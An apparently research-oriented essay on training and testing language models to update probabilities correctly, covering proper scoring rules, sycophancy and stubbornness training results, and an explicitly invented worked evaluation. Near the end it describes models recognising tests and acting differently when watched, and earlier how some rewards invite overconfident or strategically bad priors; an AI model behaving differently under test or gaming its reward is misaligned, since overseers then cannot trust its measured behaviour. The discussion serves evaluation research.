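Outcomes can correct a misjudged likelihood, provided that the score rewards honest probabilities. Suppose that, given all the evidence the model has seen, a claim is true with probability p, and the model states q. The Brier score penalises it by (1 − q)² if the claim is true and by q² if it is false. The expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

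The model cannot affect p(1 − p), so it does best when q = p. A score with this property is a proper scoring rule. If the trainer scores the model before and after it sees the evidence, the best answers are the correct prior and the correct posterior, and the change between them is the warranted update.

Some natural-looking scores lack this property. If the penalty is the absolute difference between q and the outcome, its expected value is p + q(1 − 2p). With a posterior of 63%, this falls as q rises, so the model does best by stating 100%. Rewarding only right answers similarly pushes the model's probability of choosing the likelier answer toward 100%. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) therefore predicts that such training will produce overconfident models. It describes an alternative reward that starts at 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts the probability the model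 gave that answer. On average, this reward pushes the model in the direction that improves its Brier score.

A model can be well calibrated without updating. In the worked case, B is correct 80% of the time before the source speaks, so a model that ignores the source and always says 80% is perfectly calibrated over many such cases. An exact Bayesian has a lower average Brier penalty, 0.143 compared with 0.160, but individual outcomes vary so much that it takes about 160 cases for the difference to reach twice its standard error. Training on outcomes therefore requires a lot of data to teach moderate updates.

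### What training with these rewards has measured

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had a model reason, answer a question and state its confidence. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty. If an answer has probability p of being correct, the expected reward is highest when the model states confidence p, and it equals p − p(1 − p) = p². The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and stating its confidence honestly.

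The logarithmic score is also proper but does not work in this combination. An answer with a 50% chance of being correct, reported at 50% confidence, has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer reported at 0% confidence gets a higher reward of 0.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 37 percentage points after ordinary training on correctness and 3 points after training with the combined reward. Accuracy was almost the same, at 63.0% and 62.1%. On six other sets of questions, the gap was 46 points after ordinary training and 21 with the combined reward. The training data left out some of the relevant paragraphs, so Damani and colleagues could have tested updating by asking the same question before and after supplying a missing paragraph,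 but they measured the calibration of final answers instead.

Later variants keep that focus. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) points out that under the combined reward, correct and wrong answers both earn 0 if the model states 0% confidence. Its alternative reward gives every correct answer at least 1 and every wrong answer at most 0. *RL-ARC* (2026) adds the confidence the model expresses during its reasoning.

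Researchers have trained forecasting models on real events using the Brier score. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) asked a 14-billion-parameter model for one probability per question. *FutureWorld* (2026) trains agents that search for information, saves a new version after each day of training, and tracks the accuracy and calibration of their forecasts. A single probability per question can't show how a model updates. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) also warns that forecasts can drift towards 0% or 100% when training continues too long. One likely reason is that a model can learn the outcome of a question it sees repeatedly, and giving that outcome 100% is then the best answer. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) adds that rewarding a single outcome can teach a model to produce reasoning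 that merely justifies that outcome.

*AlphaBet* (2026) comes closer to training the update itself. It uses each event's outcome to supervise an agent's decisions at several dates, each with different information available. It notes that earlier methods mostly trained isolated forecasts. For conversations, *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) trains a separate model to predict, at each turn, how often answers with a given confidence are correct. But as *Not One Belief* (2026) observes, that work measures how well confidence tracks correctness. A model could be calibrated at every turn and still under-update, like the model that always gives 80%. Samanta and colleagues likewise found departures from Bayes' rule during a conversation, which accuracy at the last turn can miss.

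If a model's reward adds the scores for its first and revised probabilities, the model does best by being honest both times. *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) rewards improvement when models revise their own reasoning, with the highest revision reward for turning a wrong answer into a right one. If a reward for improvement were the only one applied to probabilities, it would encourage the model to state a bad prior. For example, a model that believes a claim with 80% probability has an expected Brier penalty of 0.16 if it says 80% and 0.80 if it says 0%, so starting at 0% leaves far more room to improve.

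### Why training against capitulation produces stubbornness

Much training against sycophancy uses only examples in which the user is wrong. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), each training pair is a question and the same question with a user's preference for an incorrect answer added. The model is trained to respond to the second version as it did to the first, so the warranted update is zero in every example. Ignoring the user's suggestion is the right policy when the suggestion is always wrong, but a model that learns this policy will also ignore users who are right.

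*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested models on 1,000 questions they had answered wrongly, with a user tentatively suggesting the correct answer. Models fine-tuned on examples of resistance accepted only 27% to 47% of these corrections, while models trained with the paper's own method, which rewards reasoning about uncertain cases, accepted 65% to 80%. Imbalanced training can also make a model too ready to agree. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), a model trained on arithmetic problems in which the user was always right also confirmed users' wrong answers.

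*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) compares one-sided training with a balanced version, which uses equal numbers of cases where the model should keep its answer and cases where it should change it. Two small models debated trivia questions, and the researchers generated several possible replies at each turn. They scored each reply by how many correct answers it led to, then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring replies.

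| Model and training | Right after a wrong challenge | Right after a valid correction | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, none | 27% | 59% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, resistance only | 55% | 19% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, balanced | 62% | 60% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, none | 55% | 62% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, acceptance only | 42% | 66% | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, resistance only | 51% | 14% | 32% |
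| Llama 3.1 70B, balanced | 80% | 69% | 75% |

Resistance training nearly eliminated the larger model's response to valid corrections and did not help it resist wrong challenges. In a separate "Are you sure?" test, the resistance-trained model's accuracy fell only from 43.9% to 43.5%, while the untrained model's fell from 73% to 40% and the balanced model's stayed at 73%. The size of the fall alone is a misleading measure of success, because some of the resistance-trained models had stopped answering questions.

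*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) extends this approach to dialogues with three attempts at persuasion. One of its two training sets rewards only resistance to misinformation, while the other adds examples in which the model accepts a valid correction. *Wavering Oracles* (2026) explains why a test should report how often a model accepts correct suggestions and how often it accepts wrong ones, rather than only the difference between the two rates. That difference is five percentage points for a model that accepts 10% of correct suggestions and 5% of wrong ones, and also for a model that accepts 95% and 90%.

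### What a balanced training set contains

Training a model on equal numbers of right and wrong challenges does not guarantee that it will update by the right amount. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues could correctly predict in 96% of cases whether their balanced 8B model would switch answers, mainly from the probabilities it gave to its own answer and the proposed one. How confident the other speaker sounded made no significant difference. The model had learned to choose the more plausible answer, which is useful in trivia but doesn't require judging how strong the new evidence is.

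The proportion of valid challenges in the training data also affects how much the model learns to lower its confidence when challenged. For example, an objection from the earlier user, who objects to 90% of wrong answers and 60% of right ones, should lower an 80% belief to 73%. In a training set where half of all challenged answers are wrong, the same objection would warrant a belief of 50%. A trainer should therefore keep the proportion of valid challenges realistic, or state each source's reliability and make the outcomes match it.

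The training set should include some evidence that warrants a large change in belief, some that warrants a small change and some that warrants none. The table gives examples for a two-option question where the model starts with 80% belief in option B.

| New information | Correct belief in B | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| A source that is right 95% of the time says A | 17% | −2.94 |
| A source that is right 55% of the time says A | 77% | −0.20 |
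| A source that is right half the time says A | 80% | 0 |
| The user pastes a second copy of a report the model has already read | 80% | 0 |
| A source that is right 95% of the time says B | 99% | +2.94 |

Training examples should present each kind of evidence in confident and hesitant wording, in long and short messages, and from both users and third parties. Otherwise the model can learn to make large updates whenever a message is long or confident. The priors should vary too, so that the model cannot learn one final answer for each kind of source. Where a program can compute the posterior, that number is a clearer training target than a single outcome.

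The training set should also include cases where evidence is withdrawn. Suppose two independent reports, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, raise a belief from 50% to 90%. If one report is withdrawn, the belief should fall to 75%, because the other still supports the claim. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) found that models often abandon an answer that the remaining evidence still justifies. Instructions to reconsider helped modestly. Fine-tuning helped much more, but its gains varied between models and conditions, and some may come from regularities in the training task.

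## A complete evaluation, worked through with numbers

Suppose a company wants a language model to answer factual questions from its staff, who will often tell the model a second opinion they have heard. Before using the model, the company's test team checks whether second opinions change the model's confidence by the right amount. The company, the model and all its results are invented.

### Choosing the standard

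The team chooses the standard first, because the standard determines which questions to collect and what the results can show.

| Situation | Standard | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tester writes the rules that generate the evidence | Exact posterior | The size of each error | Whether the model judges ordinary evidence well |
| The prompt states the source's accuracy | The model's prior, updated by the stated accuracy | The update ratio at each strength of evidence | Whether the model can judge a source unaided |
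| Nobody knows the likelihoods | The model's own prior and likelihoods | Whether its probabilities agree with one another | Whether its likelihoods are right |
| News about a real event | Change in a crowd's forecast or a market price | Whether the model moves as informed people do | The right size, if the crowd is wrong or knows more |
| Many updates on open questions | Martingale property | Predictable errors across the set | The right size of any one update |
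| Repeated, reordered or withdrawn evidence | The model's belief in a matched conversation | Changes that should not occur | Whether the first update was the right size |

The company can tell the model how accurate a second opinion is, so the team uses the stated accuracy. Later, the team will use the model's own likelihoods to look for the cause of any error.

### The design

The team collects 600 two-option questions for which the model's prior for option A is between 20% and 80%, because priors near certainty leave too little room for measurement. Even within this range, a correct posterior can reach 97%, so the team prompts the model for percentages with one decimal place.

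The source is right 54.5%, 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, which gives likelihood ratios of 1.2, 1.5, 2.33, 4 and 9. It says A in one copy of the conversation and B in another, so it supports the model's preferred answer once and opposes it once. The source is the user in half of the copies and a colleague with the same record in the other half. The model never sees its earlier answer.

Two controls give the model no information about the correct answer. One blanks out the source's answer, which shows how much the model's confidence shifts when only the wording changes. The other uses a source that is right half the time, which shows whether the model moves towards any answer it is given. Including the prior, each question has 27 versions. Five readings of each version require 81,000 short answers in total.

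Because each source says A and B equally often, it is right in half of the copies, whatever its stated accuracy. This does not affect the warranted update, since each copy is a separate conversation. But if the team also scores the posteriors against the true answers, it should weight the copies to match the stated accuracy. For the 90% source, it would give a weight of 0.9 to copies where the source is right and 0.1 to the others.

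The team averages the five readings of each version and converts the average to log-odds. For example, the model gives A a probability of 65%, and a source with 80% accuracy says B. The model's belief in A falls to 35%, a change of 1.24 in log-odds towards the source's answer. The warranted change is 1.39, which would have lowered the belief to 32%.

### Limits and sample size

The team sets its limits before collecting the data. A limit of 20% on the update ratio would be too strict for the weakest source, because 20% of its warranted change of 0.18 is less than 0.04, which is smaller than the measurement error. The team therefore allows an error of 0.10 in log-odds or 15% of the warranted change, whichever is larger. The model passes at a given strength if the whole 95% interval for its mean error is within the limit and fails if the whole interval is outside. Otherwise the result is unresolved.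 Jhang similarly fixed the smallest effects of interest and the wording of the verdicts before the formal runs.

For each question and strength, the team takes half the difference in log-odds between the copy where the source says A and the copy where it says B. This is the average change towards the source's answer, and the prior cancels out. The number of questions needed to detect an error of a given size is

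7.85 × (variance between questions + noise variance / readings per version) / (size of error)²

The factor of 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the error and a 5% chance of a false alarm. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives a formula of this form for comparing two models. In the company's pilot, the change has a standard deviation of 0.6 between questions and 0.5 between repeated measurements of the same question. Detecting an error of 0.10 then takes 479 questions with one measurement per version, 322 with five and 303 with ten, so there is little reason to take more than five.

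It takes more questions to show that a model changes its beliefs by the right amount. If a model's average change is exactly right, the test needs 533 questions with five readings to give it a 90% chance of passing at a weak strength. The team chose 600 to leave a margin.

Repeated readings help more when the team compares the user with the colleague. Both ask about the same questions, so most of the variation between questions cancels out, but the noise in both measurements remains. If the true difference between speakers has a standard deviation of 0.2 across questions, detecting an average difference of 0.05 takes about 1,700 questions with one reading and 440 with five. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found the same pattern in comparisons between models, where noise from repeated answers was usually larger than noise from the choice of questions. Running the same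 questions again measures only the noise from repeated answers, so it can't show whether different questions would give the same result.

Lowering the sampling temperature is not a good way to remove noise. Miller gives an example in which a temperature of zero triples the variance between questions, because every probability becomes 0 or 1. Lowering the temperature may also change the behaviour the team wants to measure.

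The 20 versions of a question with an informative source are not independent tests, because a question on which the model is easily swayed will affect all of them. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites a formula for how much this inflates the variance of an average:

1 + correlation × (versions per question − 1)

With a correlation of 0.3 and 20 versions, the result is 6.7. The 12,000 versions contain about as much information as 1,800 independent ones, so a standard error that ignores the grouping is too small by a factor of 2.6. In one of Miller's examples with real data, the factor was 3. The team avoids the problem by calculating one value per question for each mean. For fitted lines, it repeatedly resamples whole questions with all their versions.

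*GYROval* also cites about 50 groups as the usual minimum for clustered standard errors. Grouping by question gives 600 groups, which is plenty. But for a claim that larger models update better, each model is a group, and few studies test 50 models.

### The results

The table shows the mean changes towards the source's answer, averaged over both speakers. Their 95% intervals extend about 0.05 in each direction.

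| Source's accuracy | Warranted change | Observed change | Update ratio | Posterior from a 50% prior | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54.5% | 0.18 | 0.45 | 2.5 | 61% | fail |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 65% | fail |
| 70% | 0.85 | 0.95 | 1.1 | 72% | unresolved |
| 80% | 1.39 | 1.25 | 0.9 | 78% | pass |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.60 | 0.7 | 83% | fail |

The model gives the weakest evidence about 2.5 times its proper weight and underweights the strongest by about a quarter. Augenblick and colleagues found a similar pattern in people. Testing five evidence strengths creates five chances for a false alarm, so the team also applies Holm's correction, which uses a stricter threshold for significance when there are several tests. All three failures remain statistically significant after the correction. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluations, includes this correction and standard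 errors for grouped questions.

Most single-number summaries would hide this result. The five observed changes add up to 4.85, which is 97% of the warranted total of 5.02. The correlation between observed and warranted changes is 0.99, but it would be the same if every observed change were half as large. The average ratio of observed to warranted change is 1.34, which suggests over-updating, while a line fitted through the origin has a slope of 0.83, which suggests under-updating.

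An ordinary fitted line, with a slope of 0.57 and an intercept of 0.39, is more informative. The model's update grows by only 0.57 for each extra unit of warranted change. According to the line, the model updates by the correct amount when a source is right about 72% of the time, too much when the source is less accurate, and too little when it is more accurate.

Most of the 0.39 intercept comes from fitting a straight line to a curved relationship. The line predicts that even a worthless source moves the model by 0.39. The curve 1.04 × (warranted change)^0.52 fits the five means slightly better and predicts no movement for a worthless source. In the control, the source that is right half the time moves the model by 0.02 when it is the colleague and by 0.14 when it is the user, and both values are closer to the curve's prediction than to the line's.

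These errors could matter a great deal to the company. If five independent colleagues, each right 54.5% of the time, give the same answer, a belief of 50% in that answer should rise to 71%. If the model made its usual error each time, its belief would rise to 90%. One opinion from a source that is right 90% of the time raises the model's belief only to 83%, so five weak opinions would move it more than one strong one.

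### Finding the cause

Psychologists had a similar problem explaining why people under-update. In *Misaggregation Explains Conservative Inference About Normally Distributed Populations*, Wheeler and Edwards tested three explanations: people might misjudge each piece of evidence, combine the pieces badly, or distort the answers they report. A language model may also neglect its prior or defer to the speaker. The team adds one condition for each of four possible causes.

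| Possible cause | Added condition | Result that would point to it | This model's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misjudged evidence | Ask separately how often the source would say A if A is right and if B is right | The implied likelihood ratios are wrong in the same way as the updates | 1.5 instead of 1.2 for the weakest source, 4.6 instead of 9 for the strongest |
| Neglected prior | State a prior in the prompt and vary it while the evidence stays the same | Posterior log-odds rise by less than 1 for each unit of prior log-odds | They rise by 0.97 |
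| Arithmetic | State the prior and both likelihoods, and ask for the posterior | The answers are still wrong | Within 1 percentage point |
| Deference to the speaker | Compare the user with a colleague who has the same record | The model moves further for the user | 0.12 further at every strength |

The main cause is that the model misjudges the evidence. It estimates that the strongest source would answer A 82% of the time if A were right and 18% if B were right, although the prompt gives the source's accuracy as 90%. These likelihoods imply a change of 1.52 in log odds, and the model moves by 1.54 when the colleague is the source. Its updates are consistent with its own likelihoods, so it would have passed if the team had used those as the standard.

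The model may have reason to doubt the stated accuracy, since a person who claims to be right 90% of the time may be exaggerating. The team can test this by showing the model a long record of the source's checked answers. If the model then gives the right likelihoods, it was discounting the claim, and the company should supply records along with second opinions.

*Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) describes an experiment like the one for the neglected prior. The researchers kept a patient's clinical evidence the same and told the model that the earlier risk of needing a ventilator was 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. The model's new estimates followed the stated risk, and misleading values could make them less accurate. Following a stated prior can be correct, because an exact Bayesian does it too. With the same evidence, an exact Bayesian's posteriors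 for priors of 10% and 90% should differ by 4.39 in log-odds. A difference of 2.2 would mean a prior weight of 0.5.

The main results could not have revealed this fault, because they average supporting and opposing advice. If the model's average confidence is 70% and its prior weight is 0.5, opposing advice moves it 0.42 too far and supporting advice moves it 0.42 too little. These errors cancel in the average, so the team should report results for each kind of advice separately.

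The arithmetic condition also checks for distorted answers. A model that avoids stating extreme percentages would answer too low even when the prompt supplied everything needed to calculate 97%. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same approach for decisions. When the researchers gave a model the probabilities, it reliably chose the best action, so an inability to choose probably did not cause its earlier mistakes. If a model reasons in writing, the team should also check the numbers in that reasoning. In the coin experiments by Li and colleagues, models' answers followed the count they had written even when it was wrong.

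Deference has a smaller effect, since a difference of 0.12 would move a belief from 50% to 53%. The comparison is fair because the stated record makes the user and the colleague equally reliable. Users rarely state a record in ordinary conversation, so the team could add a version in which the user only says "I think it's B. Are you sure?" *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) compares this kind of pressure with real evidence, which it presents both as a reference note and as the user's own claim.

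### Passing without updating well

A model could recognise the test, because few real users say they are right 54.5% of the time, and update more carefully than it would in ordinary use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models whether transcripts came from tests or real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the models would rate the test as more test-like about 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The newest model from each of three major developers did better than that developer's older ones.

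Recognising a test does not always change a model's behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes one study in which stated suspicion of being tested had little effect on benchmark results and another in which it made a model refuse more often. In *SayDo* (2026), a test of models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of episodes where its reasoning mentioned a possible test and in 39% of the other episodes. Claude Fable 5.2's reasoning summaries never mentioned a possible test, but a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

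The team can measure how recognisable its test is by mixing the test transcripts with real conversations and asking the model to tell them apart. The real conversations should come from the same family of models, because a mixture of models could distort the result. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues found that differences between the models that wrote the replies accounted for 11% of the variation in the scores.

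A model could also apply Bayes' rule only when given percentages. To check, the team builds a matched set in ordinary language. In one version, the prompt states that a colleague, Dana, was right on 18 of her last 20 answers. In the other, the user mentions the same 20 answers one at a time during a long chat, saying whether each was right but never giving a total. In both, Dana then offers an opinion on a new question.

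Both versions contain the same evidence, so the model should update by the same amount. An observer who started with no view of Dana's accuracy should expect her to be right with probability 19/22, or 86%, which warrants a change of 1.85. This is less than the 2.20 warranted by a known accuracy of 90%, because 20 answers are a small sample. Suppose the company's model moves by 1.45 when it is given the total and by 0.70 when it has to gather the record from the chat. The second change is less than half of the warranted amount, and staff are most likely to provide the evidence in that form. In the coin tests by Li and colleagues, replacing a list of tosses with a summary changed the size of the next update by factors of 1.6 to 2.5 in five of six models, and neither form consistently produced the larger change.

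The ordinary-language version also looks less like a test, so the difference between 1.45 and 0.70 could come from the missing total or from the casual setting. Testing two more versions would separate these explanations. One would give the total in a casual chat, and the other would list the 20 results in a formal prompt. Format can matter a lot. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites work by the UK AI Security Institute in which sycophancy scores differed by 24 percentage points between prompts phrased as questions and other prompts.

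### What the report must state

Another team needs the following information to repeat the evaluation:

- **Model:** the exact version, the dates of the runs, the system prompt, the temperature and the reasoning setting. The report should also name any program between the tester and the model. One such program updated itself during a trial run of Jhang's, who discarded the results and started again.
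- **Prompts:** the full text of every version, the order of the options, and whether the model could see its earlier answers.
- **Questions:** where they came from, how the team selected them, and the distribution of the model's priors.
- **Standard:** the formula for the warranted change and the source of each number in it.
- **Readings:** how the team obtained each probability, the number of readings per version, the rules for averaging and clipping, and how many readings clipping changed.
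- **Plan:** the limits, the sample size calculation and the date on which the team fixed them, with every later departure from the plan.
- **Missing answers:** the number of refusals and unreadable replies in each version, and whether the verdict survives the worst case. Jhang replaced missing answers with the values least favourable to the conclusion and checked whether it still held.
- **Results:** the mean change at each strength with its interval, separately for supporting and opposing advice and for each speaker, as well as the controls, the slope and the intercept.
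- **Noise:** the variation between questions and between repeated readings, as separate figures, and how the analysis grouped the answers.
- **Checks on the verdict:** the four added conditions, the matched set in ordinary language, and how often the model recognised the test.

The team should also publish a record for every question. *Identification and Honest Recovery from Semantic Observation Kernels* (2026) prints an example record containing the evidence, the rule for presenting it, the probabilities the model returned and an independent reference posterior. There, the model put almost all its probability on a falling market, while the reference posterior put most of its probability on a rising one. With such records, another team can recalculate the updates under a different standard, even after the developer has withdrawn the model.
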